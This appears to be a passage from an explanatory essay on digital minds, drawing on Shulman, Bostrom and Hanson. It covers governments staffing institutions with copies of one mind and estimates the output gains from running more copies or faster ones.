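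Governments, too, normally depend on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. Shulman thinks a government could instead staff its army, police and bureaucracy with copies of a single tested mind, and use them either to protect a liberal constitution or to impose a permanent tyranny. Bostrom and Shulman add that if anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy would have to restrict their production or give up one person, one vote.

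### More copies or faster ones

Running more copies could easily raise output by more than shared goals would. If output rises with labor to the power 0.6 and the amount of equipment stays the same, an organization could match the middle multiplier of 1.24 by adding a little over 40 percent more workers. Matching the high multiplier would take about three times as many workers, and a tenfold increase in output would take 46 times as many. If equipment grew along with the workforce, ten times as many workers would produce ten times the output, apart from the effect of extra coordination. Software copies could reach these numbers quickly if someone paid for the computers.

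Speed could matter even more. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than people, given enough hardware. They cite an estimate by Hanson that doubling the speed would at first require little more than twice as much hardware, about the same as running twice as many copies. A single copy running ten times as fast also avoids the communication that ten copies would need to divide the work.

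Work that depends on the outside world would limit the gain from speed. If waiting for deliveries and experiments takes up a tenth of a project's time, making the rest a thousand times faster would make the whole project only about ten times faster. That is still about five times the high estimate of the gain from shared goals, and it would not require the copies to share goals.
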